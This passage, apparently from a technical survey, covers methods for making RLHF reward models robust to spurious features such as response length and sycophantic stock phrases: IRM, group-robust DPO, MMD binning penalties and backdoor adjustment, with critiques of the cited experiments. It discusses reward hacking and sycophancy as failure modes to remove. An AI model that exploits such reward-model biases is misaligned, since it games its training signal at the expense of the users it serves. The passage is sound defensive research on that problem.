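The gradient measures whether scaling all scores in an environment slightly up or down would lower the loss there. For a preference model with margin $m$, it is $-\mathbb{E}_e[(1-\sigma(m))\,m]$, which is zero when rescaling the margins can't lower the loss.

For the pooled model, the loss in environment 1 would fall if all margins grew by 5%, and the loss in environment 2 would fall if they shrank by 19%. For the quality-only model, no rescaling lowers the loss in either environment. The only other linear model with zero penalty in this example gives both features a weight of zero. It is invariant but cannot rank responses, and its higher loss rules it out.

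The penalty weight $\lambda$ has to be large. The pooled model's average loss on the 80/20 mixture is 0.0035 lower than the quality-only model's, and its penalties add up to only 0.0004. With the losses weighted 80/20, $\lambda$ must exceed about 10 for the quality-only model to have the lower penalized loss.

If both environments had a mean length difference of 0.27, weights of 0.44 and 0.32 would be optimal in both. The penalty would be zero, and IRM would return the same model as ordinary training. IRM therefore can't detect a bias that every recorded source shares to the same degree.

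### What has to hold

The spurious feature's link to the label must therefore vary across the training environments, while the core feature's link to the label stays the same. The second condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because the core link has to be stable when the model omits the spurious feature.

Suppose the annotators in both environments give quality a weight of 0.60, but those in environment 1 give length a weight of 0.32 and those in environment 2 give it −0.32. IRM would not recover the quality weight here, even though the case looks ideal for it, because better answers tend to be longer. The best weight on quality alone therefore includes part of the effect of length, and is 0.76 in environment 1 and 0.44 in environment 2. Since these differ, the quality-only model fails IRM's test. The only nonzero weights that pass are 0.60 on quality and −0.30 on length, so a developer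 who wanted to remove a bias towards long answers would get a model biased against them.

The numbers in the table avoid this problem only because the annotators' own weight on quality rises from 0.44 to 0.76, just enough to offset their changed taste for length. The problem disappears if quality and length are uncorrelated among the pairs annotators see, which a developer can sometimes arrange when choosing the pairs.

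Differences in how carefully annotators label have a similar effect. If the annotators in environment 2 of the table flipped 10% of their labels at random, the weights that pass would be 0.57 on quality and −0.14 on length.

IRM also needs enough environments, and two can be too few. Suppose a second spurious feature, formality, is correlated with quality as strongly as length is, but not with length. Its mean difference is 0.10 in environment 1 and 0.34 in environment 2. Formality rises by as much as length falls, so the sum of the two has a mean difference of 0.37 in both environments. A model that uses only quality and this sum has the same best weights in both: 0.46 on quality and 0.14 on each of the other two features. Its loss is 0.646, lower than the 0.648 of a model that uses quality alone, so IRM selects it. In a third environment where length and formality both fell, its weights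 would no longer be optimal.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this pattern for a model of classification in which Gaussian features depend on the label. With linear features and unlimited data, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more environments than spurious dimensions. Otherwise it relies on spurious features, and some predictors that use only those features have a lower training loss than the right one. Text has many features that might be spurious, and a preference dataset rarely has more than a handful of recorded sources to use as environments.

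Finally, invariance matters only if something relevant is hidden from the model. *Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021) studies systems that observe some features of a case, choose an action and receive a reward, such as software that chooses a drug dose from a patient's record. The environment may change the distribution of observed and hidden features, but not how the reward depends on them. The paper proves that if nothing is hidden, a developer can pool the data, train on all the features and ignore invariance.

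The same holds for preference models. If annotators respond only to quality and the model's inputs capture it fully, length gets no weight. So when the best weight on length differs between sources, the inputs probably omit part of what makes an answer good, or who judged it.

When some features are hidden, Saengkyongam and colleagues show that the best policy among those built on invariant features also has the best worst-case reward among all policies. This result requires strong assumptions. Some set of features has to be invariant, any invariance found in the observed environments has to hold in the unseen ones, and the possible environments have to include some in which the unstable features carry no information about the hidden ones. Without such environments, using an unstable feature may increase reward in every environment, as using length does in groups A and B.

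### From poor benchmark results to a controlled test

According to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), Arjovsky and colleagues proved that if the training environments are diverse enough, a linear predictor that is invariant across them is invariant across all environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues then constructed a predictor for the non-linear case that nearly minimises the penalised objective and nearly matches the right predictor on training data, but behaves like an ordinarily trained model once the test environment is far enough from the training ones. If the spurious correlations reverse, its accuracy is close to zero. The construction does not prove that training would find such a predictor.

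Experiments were discouraging too. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) recounts that large benchmarks published in 2021 cast doubt on whether IRM beats ordinary training, and that one of them, WILDS, found no consistent advantage on naturally occurring shifts, including shifts in text. Another 2021 study tested IRM on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and found little benefit when the environments were genres of text. IRM did better when the researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was. Genres differ in many ways, but not necessarily in the strength of the bias the developer wants to remove.

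Grunenwald and colleagues therefore built environments that differed in exactly this way. They used three datasets: book reviews labelled as helpful or unhelpful, news articles labelled by topic, and film plots labelled as thriller or romance. They created a shortcut in each dataset in three ways. First, they inserted a neutral word such as "moon" or "sun" before common function words, which matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. Second, they used a hidden confounder that influenced both the label and the inserted word. Third, they selected examples so that a feature such as text length correlated with the label. They reversed the shortcut in the test data. They froze the language model and trained only a linear layer on top, so the IRM and ordinary models differed only in the training objective.

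IRM did better than ordinary training on the reversed test data in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. With the inserted words, accuracy on book reviews was 12% after ordinary training and 67% after IRM. On data like the training data, IRM was 2.2 to 11.7 points worse, as expected of a model that gives up a cue that still works there. IRM had no advantage when the environments were identical, but even a small difference in the shortcut's strength between them was often enough for it to help.

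Two details weaken this result. The team chose $\lambda$ by accuracy on reversed data, which a developer preparing for an unknown shift wouldn't have. The paper also states that IRM beat ordinary training at every value of $\lambda$ it tried, but in its tuning results for confounding, ordinary training did better in all twelve combinations of dataset and label noise. Those results are averages over different shortcut strengths, but they are hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where IRM gained 6.9 to 45.5 points under confounding.

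The paper also tested more meaningful cues. For ten pairs of professions, such as physician and nurse, the team selected online biographies so that gender matched the stereotype 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. When this correlation was reversed, average accuracy was 43% with ordinary training and 79% with IRM.

In film reviews, the team linked one actor's name to praise and another's to criticism. A strong penalty cut the accuracy lost to a misleading name from 19 points to 5, but lowered accuracy across all test reviews from 74% to 70%. A milder penalty kept overall accuracy at about 75%, but only cut the loss from a misleading name to 15 points. Actors' names already carry associations from the language model's original training, which may be why removing their influence lowered overall accuracy more here.

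IRM fails if the confounder's own effect on the label differs between environments, because no stable relationship then exists. Grunenwald and colleagues also warn about changes between environments in how common each label is, when the label shapes the text rather than the reverse. Pairwise comparisons avoid this second problem because a developer can randomise which response comes first, so that each label is correct half the time in every source.

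### Rewards and preferences

In *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) apply the IRM penalty to rewards learned from demonstrations rather than comparisons. They treat each expert as an environment and assume that all experts pursue the same goal but also have personal preferences. In the simplest version of their method, the penalty for an expert is the squared distance between the average features of that expert's behaviour and those of the behaviour the reward model predicts. If the features record the route, experts who take different routes to the same goal can't all match a single prediction, so the penalty pushes the features towards what the routes share.

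In a small grid world, three groups of experts took different paths between the same two corners, and one path was far more common than the others. Ordinary training overfitted to the recorded paths. With the penalty, the learned reward accounted for the different paths and led towards the goal.

The harder test used five simulated robots. The researchers learned a reward, changed the simulation's physics, and trained a new controller from scratch on that reward. When they changed body mass, the penalty led to a higher average true reward than both ordinary training and a standard smoothness penalty in 14 of 15 combinations of robot and learning algorithm. For the four-legged "Ant" under one algorithm, the scores were 1,880 with the penalty, 1,194 with smoothing and 581 with neither.

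The variation between runs was often as large as the differences. Ovinnikov and colleagues picked the penalty weight separately for each robot, and they name the lack of an automatic way to choose it as the method's main limitation. The demonstrations came from trained controllers with random noise added to some of their actions. The robot results therefore show that the learned rewards transfer better, but not that the penalty removed the experts' personal preferences.

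For comparisons with recorded groups, the more direct method is worst-case training. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimise the largest DPO loss over the groups. They give each group $g$ a weight $\alpha_g$, with the weights adding up to one, and solve

$$\min_\pi \max_\alpha \sum_g \alpha_g\, L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, D_g),$$

where $D_g$ is the group's data. Each step draws a pair from one group, multiplies that group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss on the pair, and rescales all the weights. It then updates the policy in proportion to the group's new weight. A correction for group size keeps small groups from losing out. For log-linear policies, the average of the policy's weights over $T$ steps has a worst-group loss that approaches the best possible one at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$.

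They tested the method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The preferred response was the most popular answer in a country, and the rejected response was another option chosen at random. They fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter model using a variant of DPO with a squared loss. Group weighting improved loss and accuracy for the country where the model performed worst, and narrowed the gap between countries. They report no significant advantage when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn, and they acknowledge that optimizing for the worst case can lower average performance.

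Ramesh and colleagues add the group's name to the prompt so that the policy can learn a different answer for each country. This suits their aim of serving every group well. It also supplies a variable that would otherwise be hidden, but only for groups in the training data. With group A named in the prompt, the policy could give length the full weight of 2.20, and it would have learned nothing about group C.

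Recommendation data often already include information that can define environments, such as the date of each choice. *CIRR* (Sun, 2025) adds the IRM penalty to a system that recommends products and films, with time periods and levels of user activity as environments. Removing the component that contains the penalty lowered a standard ranking score on product data from 0.297 to 0.281. This is weak evidence for invariance because the component includes more than the penalty. The paper also lists one training environment and three test environments, so it is unclear which environments were compared to compute the penalty during training.

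Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that an invariance penalty can do harm. They used reinforcement learning to train a 14-billion-parameter model on safety, moral and mathematical tasks, each in several formats that served as environments. A fixed rule could grade formats such as multiple choice, while a language model judged the open-ended answers. Their baseline penalty, V-REx, increases with the differences in loss between environments. A model can reduce these differences by improving in the harder format or getting worse in the easier one, and the penalty's gradient pushes in both directions.

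Wang and colleagues therefore hold the easier format's performance fixed as a target and apply the penalty only to the open-ended formats. The table shows the share of tasks the model answered correctly in every format, in the runs with one of their two reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Training | Safety | Safety, new prompts | Moral reasoning | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 71% | 14% | 34% | 65% |
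| V-REx penalty | 35% | 9% | 7% | 61% |
| One-sided penalty | 85% | 61% | 60% | 64% |

The V-REx penalty did the least damage in mathematics, where a rule can grade most items and the formats are about equally reliable. That fits the explanation, but the results combine all formats, so they don't directly show that the easier ones got worse. IRM's penalty is less prone to this failure because it doesn't compare loss levels between environments. An environment with a high loss incurs no penalty if rescaling the scores would not reduce that loss.

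## Reward models made insensitive to a named feature

A developer who can name a spurious feature, such as length, in advance can work with a single source of data instead of several environments. The developer then aims for a reward model whose output would stay the same if that feature alone were different.

### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch and colleagues call this property counterfactual invariance. Let $Z$ be the spurious feature and $X$ the text, which for a reward model means the prompt and response together. Let $X(z)$ be the text that would have existed had $Z$ taken the value $z$, all else being equal. A model $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if, with probability one,

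$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

The text $X(z)$ includes whatever the feature brings with it, such as the useful detail in an enthusiastic reviewer's longer review.

The definition applies to each response separately, which makes it hard to test. A dataset contains the 300-word answer that somebody wrote, but not the 100-word answer that the same person would have written under a word limit. Replacing an actor's name in a film review comes close to a true counterfactual, but changing the length of an answer rarely does. *RATE* (2024) approximates the test by using a language model to rewrite responses so that they differ in one attribute. The rewriting also changes other things, so the method compares rewrites with rewrites of rewrites, and the unintended changes cancel on average. This measures only an average effect, which can be zero even if the effects on individual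 responses are large and opposite.

Veitch and colleagues instead derive consequences of invariance that are visible in ordinary data. These depend on how the data arose.

| How the feature and the label came to be correlated | What an invariant model must satisfy |
|---|---|
| The text causes the label, and a confounder links feature and label | Output independent of the feature |
| The text causes the label, and the selection of examples links feature and label | Output independent of the feature, given the label |
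| The label causes the text | Output independent of the feature, given the label |

The second row also requires a "purely spurious" correlation, which means that once we know the feature, the part of the text that the feature doesn't affect must contain everything else relevant to the label.

In ordinary preference data, annotators read two responses and then choose one, so the text causes the label. The last row fits a film reviewer who has a star rating in mind and writes a review to justify it. It also fits artificial datasets in which a researcher decides which response will count as preferred and then edits the text to match.

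The two conditions are generally incompatible, and imposing the wrong one can do harm. Veitch and colleagues trained a model to predict from a review whether the product was clothing. In this task the label influenced the text, and the reviewer's sentiment was the unwanted feature. Penalising dependence on sentiment without conditioning on the label made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives, while conditioning on the label made it less sensitive. In another experiment, they planted a cue by altering the words "the" and "a". Switching the cue changed 1.4% of predictions under the best conditional penalty and 2.8% under the best unconditional one.

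These conditions are necessary for invariance but not sufficient. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that no set of independence conditions limits how often a model's predictions would change if the feature changed. To adapt their simplest counterexample to rewards, suppose a model gives long answers a reward of 1 and short answers a reward of 0 on half of the prompts, and does the opposite on the other half. Half of the long answers and half of the short ones get a reward of 1, so the reward is independent of length, even though changing the length of any answer would change its reward.

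### A penalty between bins

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, apply the unconditional version to reward models. They sort responses into bins by the spurious feature and penalise differences between the bins' reward distributions. To measure these differences they use maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$,

$$\text{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \sup_{\|g\| \le 1} \big(\mathbb{E}_P[g] - \mathbb{E}_Q[g]\big)^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(r,r')] + \mathbb{E}[k(s,s')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(r,s)].$$

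The first expression is the largest difference between the averages under $P$ and $Q$ of any function $g$ in a class of smooth functions. The second is easier to compute. It uses independent draws $r, r'$ from $P$ and $s, s'$ from $Q$ to compare similarity within the distributions to similarity between them, as measured by a kernel $k$ such as $k(a,b) = e^{-(a-b)^2/2}$. With this Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. If every reward is 0 or 1, and the share of rewards equal to 1 is $p$ in one bin and $q$ in the other, the squared MMD is $0.79\,(p-q)^2$.

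The training objective adds the penalty to the usual loss:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big] + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \text{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'}),$$

where $P_m$ is the distribution of rewards in bin $m$. The unconditional variant puts preferred and rejected responses in the same bins. The conditional variant computes one penalty among preferred responses and another among rejected ones. Wang and colleagues derive only the unconditional variant from their causal graph and test the conditional one as an addition. They also propose a version for DPO that replaces the reward with the probability ratio $\rho(y)$. (CausalDPO applies MMD to environments inferred from the data instead of to bins of a named feature.)

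Comparisons fix rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, so a model can avoid the penalty and still favor longer answers. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 words, another has answers of 300 and 400 words, and the model gives one point per 100 words. With two bins divided at 250 words, the rewards are 1 and 2 in the short bin and 3 and 4 in the long one. If the model subtracts 2 from every reward on the second prompt, both bins contain 1 and 2 and the penalty vanishes, but the longer answer to each prompt still scores one point higher. Narrower bins would expose this, and Wang and colleagues tried 10, 20 and 30 bins for length.

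### When long answers really are better

Now suppose that quality runs from 1 to 4 and that half of the answers are long. Long answers are equally likely to have quality 2, 3 or 4, and short answers 1, 2 or 3. A reward model whose scores equal quality gives long answers one point more on average. The squared MMD between its scores in the two length bins is 0.22, so the penalty pushes training away from this model.

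The penalty is zero only if the model assigns the same three rewards in both bins. If reward depends only on quality, answers of quality 4 must then get the same reward as answers of quality 1. A model that never ranks a worse answer above a better one would therefore have to give every answer the same reward.

The model can keep its ranking within each bin only by using length. It can subtract one point from the reward of every long answer, so that the rewards are 1, 2 and 3 in both bins. The table shows the effect on the nine equally likely pairings of a long answer with a short one.

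| Pairings of a long and a short answer | Number | Reward equal to quality | One point off for long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer better by one point | 3 | Long wins | Tie |
| Long answer better by two or three points | 3 | Long wins | Long wins |
| Equal quality | 2 | Tie | Short wins |
| Short answer better | 1 | Short wins | Short wins |

The penalty has introduced a bias against length into a model that had none.

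This is possible because Veitch and colleagues assume that the part of the text unaffected by the feature is also statistically independent of it. They acknowledge that a common cause can break this assumption, in which case their procedure discards more information than necessary. For example, capable writers may produce answers that are both longer and better, even if the length itself doesn't improve them. A model that rewards only quality is then counterfactually invariant to length, but its rewards still differ between the bins. Fawkes and Evans show more generally that invariance implies independence only after adjusting for such a common cause. If the dataset records who wrote each answer, the developer should compare long and short answers by the same writer.

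Adjustment doesn't help if length itself improves answers by allowing more detail. Counterfactual invariance then prevents the model from rewarding the extra detail, even if users everywhere want it. Veitch and colleagues prove that, for this reason, the best invariant model doesn't always have the best worst-case performance.

The conditional variant helps more when the label carries more information about quality. If every pair contains one correct and one incorrect answer, and the correct one always wins, the label fully determines quality. A perfect reward model then gives all preferred responses one reward and all rejected responses another, whatever their length. Its conditional penalty is zero, so conditioning fully solves the problem.

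Conditioning on the label helps much less when quality has four levels. Suppose the dataset pairs answers at random, the better one always wins, and a coin toss settles ties. Among preferred answers, the average quality is 3.30 for long answers and 2.54 for short ones. Among rejected answers, it is 2.46 and 1.70. Conditioning on the label reduces the gap between long and short answers from 1 point to 0.77, and the squared MMD within each group is still 0.21. The conditional penalty would therefore also push a perfect model to mark down long answers. It would help even less with noisier annotators, because noisier labels carry less information about quality.

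### Four tests of the binning penalty

Wang and colleagues tested both variants on four biases, using an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In each test they trained an ordinary reward model and the two penalised ones, then used reinforcement learning to train a policy on each.

The first test concerned sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. Each prompt contained a question and the user's tentative answer. The researchers added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to the start of the preferred response with 80% probability and the rejected response with 20% probability. They then sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. All 50 contained the phrase on 93% of prompts with the ordinary reward model, 63% with the unconditional penalty and 20% with the conditional one.

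This order fits the theory, which calls for the conditional variant when the label influences the text, as it did here because the researchers added the phrase based on which response was preferred. In the training data, 80% of responses with the phrase are preferred, compared with 20% of those without it. A reward model that judged correctness perfectly would therefore violate the unconditional constraint but satisfy the conditional one.

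The size of the improvement is harder to judge, because a single response without the phrase clears a prompt. If the phrase were equally likely on every prompt, a score of 20% would mean that about 97% of responses still contained it. The prompt template also makes the user's tentative answer correct, so the phrase is true. The test therefore measures whether the policy overuses a stock phrase, not whether it endorses users' mistakes.

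Wang and colleagues tested the length penalty on AlpacaFarm, a public dataset of instructions and responses. They trained 60 policies, varying the number of bins, the penalty weight and the limit on drift from the starting model. They compared these with 56 policies trained on an ordinary reward model, most of them with an explicit length penalty. They plot win rates over the starting model and report better trade-offs for both of their variants. They also ranked 50 responses per prompt with each reward model and found that stronger penalties moved shorter responses up the ranking. This shows that the penalty changes how length affects the reward model's ranking, but not whether the longer responses had been ranked too high.

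The third test used concepts that predict sentiment by accident. The team filtered restaurant, film and shoe reviews so that all positive reviews in a dataset involved a particular concept, such as food. The policy had to answer "positive" or "negative". The table shows results averaged over three concepts per dataset. Bias is how far a concept's presence shifts predictions towards either answer, and zero is ideal.

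| Reward model | Restaurants: accuracy / bias | Films: accuracy / bias | Shoes: accuracy / bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% / 13.9 | 74% / 18.2 | 67% / 9.9 |
| Unconditional penalty | 98% / 3.8 | 88% / 11.7 | 65% / 2.3 |
| Conditional penalty | 99% / 0.6 | 58% / 6.2 | 82% / 1.8 |

The accuracies are for reviews that mention the concept. The conditional penalty produced the lowest bias on all three datasets. On film reviews, however, its accuracy was only a little above chance, and a model that guesses at random would also have no bias.

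The theory can't explain the unconditional penalty's success here. The concept appears in the review, so both answers to a review fall into the same bin. Suppose a model ignores sentiment and rewards "positive" whenever a review mentions food and "negative" whenever it doesn't. It gives one answer a high reward and the other a low one on every review, so the two bins have identical reward distributions and the unconditional penalty is zero, even though the model is completely biased. The conditional penalty can detect this bias through negative reviews that mention food. The ordinary model's 70% on restaurant reviews is low for such an easy task, so part of the gain may come from a poor baseline run. Wang and colleagues sometimes describe the penalty as acting on the model's internal representation, which would be a stronger constraint, but their final formula uses the reward.

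The last test measured discrimination. The team selected 35,567 conversations containing demographic terms from a public preference dataset and sorted them into 60 bins by age, gender and race. They tested the policies on yes-or-no decisions about people, such as who should get priority for a kidney transplant, and estimated how much demographic attributes affected the answers. The average effect was 0.121 with the ordinary reward model, 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional one. Most of the improvement came from cases where a name was the only indication of gender and race. In those cases, however, the conditional penalty raised the effect of gender from 0.181 to 0.264.

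### Two factors and an adversary

The binning penalty covers only the features on the developer's list, and removing one bias may push the model towards another. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid naming the feature at all. Their model, CausalRM, starts from the embedding $h$, a vector that a language model computes from the prompt and response. An encoder converts it into a core factor $z_c$ with 128 dimensions and a non-core factor $z_n$ with 512. Only $z_c$ feeds the reward. The encoder minimises

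$$L_{\text{pref}}(z_c) + \lambda_1 \text{KL}(z_c) + \lambda_2 \text{KL}(z_n) + \lambda_3 \|h - \hat h(z_c, z_n)\|^2 - \lambda_4 L_{\text{adv}}(z_n).$$

$L_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual preference loss. The two KL terms keep the distribution of each factor close to a standard normal, which limits how much information each factor can carry. The squared term is the error in reconstructing $h$ from both factors with a decoder, so what $z_c$ leaves out should end up in $z_n$.

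$L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss of an adversary, a small extra predictor trained to identify the preferred response from $z_n$. The adversary learns to reduce this loss while the encoder learns to increase it. A gradient reversal layer allows both updates in a single training step. It passes $z_n$ to the adversary unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on its way back to the encoder.

It is hard to see why this should remove a spurious feature from the reward. The adversary removes from $z_n$ anything that predicts the preferred response, which in the training data includes length. The decoder then needs length to be in $z_c$ to rebuild $h$, and the preference loss also favours putting it there. In the pooled comparisons from annotator groups A and B, the better answer and the longer answer each win 80% of the time. If the model can detect both features equally well, swapping them leaves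 the objective unchanged, so training on it can't distinguish the core feature from the spurious one.

Yang and colleagues prove that the core factor is recoverable, but their theorem requires several environments in which the spurious features vary, and a learned core factor with the same distribution in all of them. Their training objective uses no environments and doesn't enforce matching distributions.

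The experimental results are nonetheless good. The team trained seven-billion-parameter models on mathematics and on dialogue. The strongest competing method overall was GoalRM, which trains the representation itself to separate preferred from rejected responses.

| Test | Ordinary reward model | GoalRM | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking pairs, mathematics | 67.9% | 68.3% | 70.1% |
| Ranking pairs, new mathematics datasets | 83.0% | 82.2% | 85.6% |
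| Ranking pairs, dialogue | 70.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Ranking pairs, new dialogue datasets | 59.7% | 60.7% | 62.3% |
| Policy's answers, mathematics | 67.8% | 72.5% | 74.0% |
| Policy's answers, new mathematics datasets | 83.1% | 88.5% | 89.6% |

In dialogue, with a language model as judge, the CausalRM policy beat the ordinary one in 55% of comparisons, lost in 12%, and tied in the rest.

To measure sensitivity to length, Yang and colleagues grouped preferred mathematics solutions by length and compared the average normalised reward of each group. The preferred solutions in this dataset are the correct ones, so similar averages across groups are a sensible target. The standard deviation across groups was 0.03 for CausalRM and 0.09 for the MMD penalty, although only the MMD penalty was set up to target length. The ordinary reward model and the other general-purpose baselines gave long solutions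 lower rewards.

In the dialogue task, 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected training responses contained the planted phrase "Sure, here is the response:". In the test data, 30% of each kind contained it, so the phrase didn't indicate which response was better. The ordinary reward model ranked 59.2% of the test pairs correctly, the model trained with the MMD penalty 67.1%, and CausalRM 70.6%. The test would have been harder if the phrase had been more common in rejected responses.

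Removing the adversary raised the length measure from 0.03 to 0.13 and cut accuracy in the phrase test by 3.3 points, so the adversary helps in practice, but not for the reason given. The limits on information don't explain the phrase result either, because recording whether a phrase is present takes only one bit.

### Guarantees that depend on variability

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, give a theorem that more closely matches their training method. They assume that hidden variables generate the text through an invertible function, so the text determines every hidden variable. The developer supplies a surrogate $S$, a recorded stand-in for the spurious feature, such as whether a response contains a stock phrase. The core variables $Z_C$ are defined as the largest set of hidden variables independent of $S$, and the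 spurious variables $Z_S$ are the rest. By the theorem, $Z_C$ can be recovered up to an invertible transformation, so the learned variables carry the same information as $Z_C$, possibly in a different form.

This definition doesn't solve the problem of long answers that really are better. If $S$ is length and quality is correlated with length, quality is not a core variable, so the guarantee means that quality is removed too.

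The main assumption, "sufficient variability", is that any event that depends on the spurious variables has different probabilities under at least two values of $S$. Ng and colleagues say that the result needs only two values, but two are never enough to satisfy the assumption when the variables are continuous. Suppose length, on some scale, is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 when $S=0$ and 1 when $S=1$. The probability that length falls between 0 and 1 is 34% in both cases, although this event depends on length. Events like this exist for any two continuous distributions.

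The gap also affects the conclusion. In this example, the distance between length and 0.5 has the same distribution under both values of $S$. Suppose quality is independent of length and $S$. Then a learned variable equal to quality plus the square of that distance would also be independent of $S$, and together with length it would fit the data as well as the true variables do. A reward model built on this variable could favour answers of extreme or medium length. The theorem for CausalRM relies on the same assumption, with environments in place of $S$.

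Ng and colleagues first train a variational autoencoder, which compresses each text into a few variables and reconstructs the text from them. An added penalty discourages dependence between the learned core variables and $S$. They then train a small reward model on the core variables alone. On simulated data with a two-valued $S$, the true and learned core variables predicted each other with an average $R^2$ of 0.83, where 1 is perfect.

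They also ran two text experiments. One used data with a planted phrase of agreement, including prompts in which the user's opinion was wrong. The other used shoe reviews in which colour was correlated with praise and size with criticism. The table shows each model's lowest accuracy across different strengths of the spurious correlation in the test data.

| Reward model | Planted phrase | Shoe reviews |
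|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 31% |
| MMD penalty | 54% | 34% |
| Core variables only | 63% | 60% |
| Random rewards | 49% | 49% |

On shoe reviews, a reward model trained on both the core and spurious learned variables reached 55%, against 31% for the ordinary model, which used text embeddings directly. Dropping the spurious variables added only 5 points, so most of the gain did not come from separating the two sets. Dropping them did reduce the average bias from 0.42 to 0.15.

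A second theorem uses differences between annotators instead of $S$. Each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of some of the hidden variables, and the core variables are those that every annotator uses. The theorem requires at least as many linearly independent sets of annotator weights as hidden variables, and no spurious variable may influence all annotators. Ng and colleagues didn't test this version. It would fail for groups A and B, which both reward length. Adding group C would not help, because length also influences its members, who prefer shorter responses.

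## Backdoor adjustment for a recorded confounder

The instruction an annotator follows and the forum where a question appears can be confounders, unlike the length of a response. Datasets often record such variables, and backdoor adjustment uses these records to estimate what annotators would prefer if the confounder had no influence on which texts they saw.

### The criterion and its premises

The treatment is the prompt $x$ together with the two responses $y_1, y_2$, and the outcome is the label $L$, which equals 1 if the annotator prefers $y_1$. A backdoor path is a route through the causal graph between treatment and outcome that includes an arrow pointing into the treatment. Landeiro and Culotta (2017), in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, state that a set of variables $U$ is sufficient for adjustment if it blocks every backdoor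 path and contains no descendants of the treatment, which here are variables that the texts influence.

If the instruction affects both the prompt and the label, the backdoor path is prompt ← instruction → label. Holding the instruction fixed blocks it. Among comparisons made under a single instruction, the prompt no longer carries any information about the instruction, so that route can't create a correlation. When $U$ meets the criterion,

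$$P(L=1 \mid do(x,y_1,y_2)) = \sum_u P(L=1 \mid x,y_1,y_2,u)\,P(u).$$

The ordinary rate in the pooled data has almost the same form:

$$P(L=1 \mid x,y_1,y_2) = \sum_u P(L=1 \mid x,y_1,y_2,u)\,P(u \mid x,y_1,y_2).$$

The pooled and adjusted rates differ only in how they weight each context. The pooled rate uses the context's share of this pair's comparisons, and the adjusted rate uses its share of the whole dataset.

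Kobalczyk and van der Schaar state three premises for preference data in terms of potential labels. A potential label is the label an annotator would give to a prompt and pair of responses, whether or not the annotator saw them. The first premise is that the recorded label is the potential label for the texts the annotator saw. The second is that, within each context, the potential labels are independent of which texts the annotator saw. This premise fails if the dataset omits a confounder. The third, called overlap, is that every prompt and pair of responses has some chance of occurring under every context.

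They stress that the second premise is about who scores the texts, not what the texts contain. A dataset in which better answers are always longer can therefore fully satisfy it.

The ban on descendants rules out some variables that might seem worth adjusting for. If annotators rate the clarity of each answer before choosing between them, comparing only answers with equal ratings would hide whatever part of the preference is due to clarity. Adjusting for a consequence can also create a correlation between otherwise unrelated variables. For example, if annotators leave comments when an answer is bad or when they are in a bad mood, then mood and answer quality are correlated among the comparisons with comments.

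### A refusal under two instructions

Suppose a user asks how to break into a phone. One response is a refusal, and the other answers the question. Some annotators are told to choose the more harmless response, and others the more helpful one.

| Instruction | Comparisons | Refusal preferred | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 80 | 72 | 90% |
| Helpfulness | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Both | 100 | 76 | 76% |

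The raw rate is 76%. If the two instructions are equally common in the whole dataset, the adjusted rate is ½ × 90% + ½ × 20% = 55%, and the margin in favor of refusing falls from 1.15 to 0.20. If helpfulness comparisons made up 70% of the dataset, the adjusted rate would be 41%, and the model would learn to comply. The adjusted rate therefore depends on how many comparisons the developer collected under each instruction, including comparisons for prompts unrelated to phones.

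The arithmetic is correct, but probably nobody wants the 55%. It describes an annotator who tosses a coin to decide which instruction to follow. The instruction defines what the annotator is judging, so it isn't a nuisance that distorts the judgment. The refusal wins when the instruction is to judge safety and loses when it is to judge usefulness, and the average doesn't measure either preference.

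The link that adjustment removes may be useful. Harmlessness instructions mostly accompany dangerous prompts, so the raw rate gives safety more weight where it matters more. Adjustment gives safety the same weight whether a user requests help breaking into a phone or a poem. A developer who wants an assistant to refuse the phone request and write the poem would do better to keep the 90% and the 20% separate, then decide which standard applies to which prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also turn to the preference within each context, rather than the average over contexts, when they discuss confounding.

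There is still a case for the adjusted rate of 55%. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, split a prediction into the same two factors as above. The first is how the label depends on the text and the context, which they assume is stable. The second is how the context depends on the text, which may change after training. They propose the overall shares $P(u)$ as a default when a developer knows nothing about the second factor in deployment. The table shows the average log loss for a model that always predicts the raw rate of 76% and one that always predicts the adjusted rate of 55%, as the share of harmlessness judgments for this prompt changes.

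| Harmlessness share in use | Actual rate | Loss with 76% | Loss with 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86.5% | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| 80%, as in training | 76% | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 34% | 1.04 | 0.73 |

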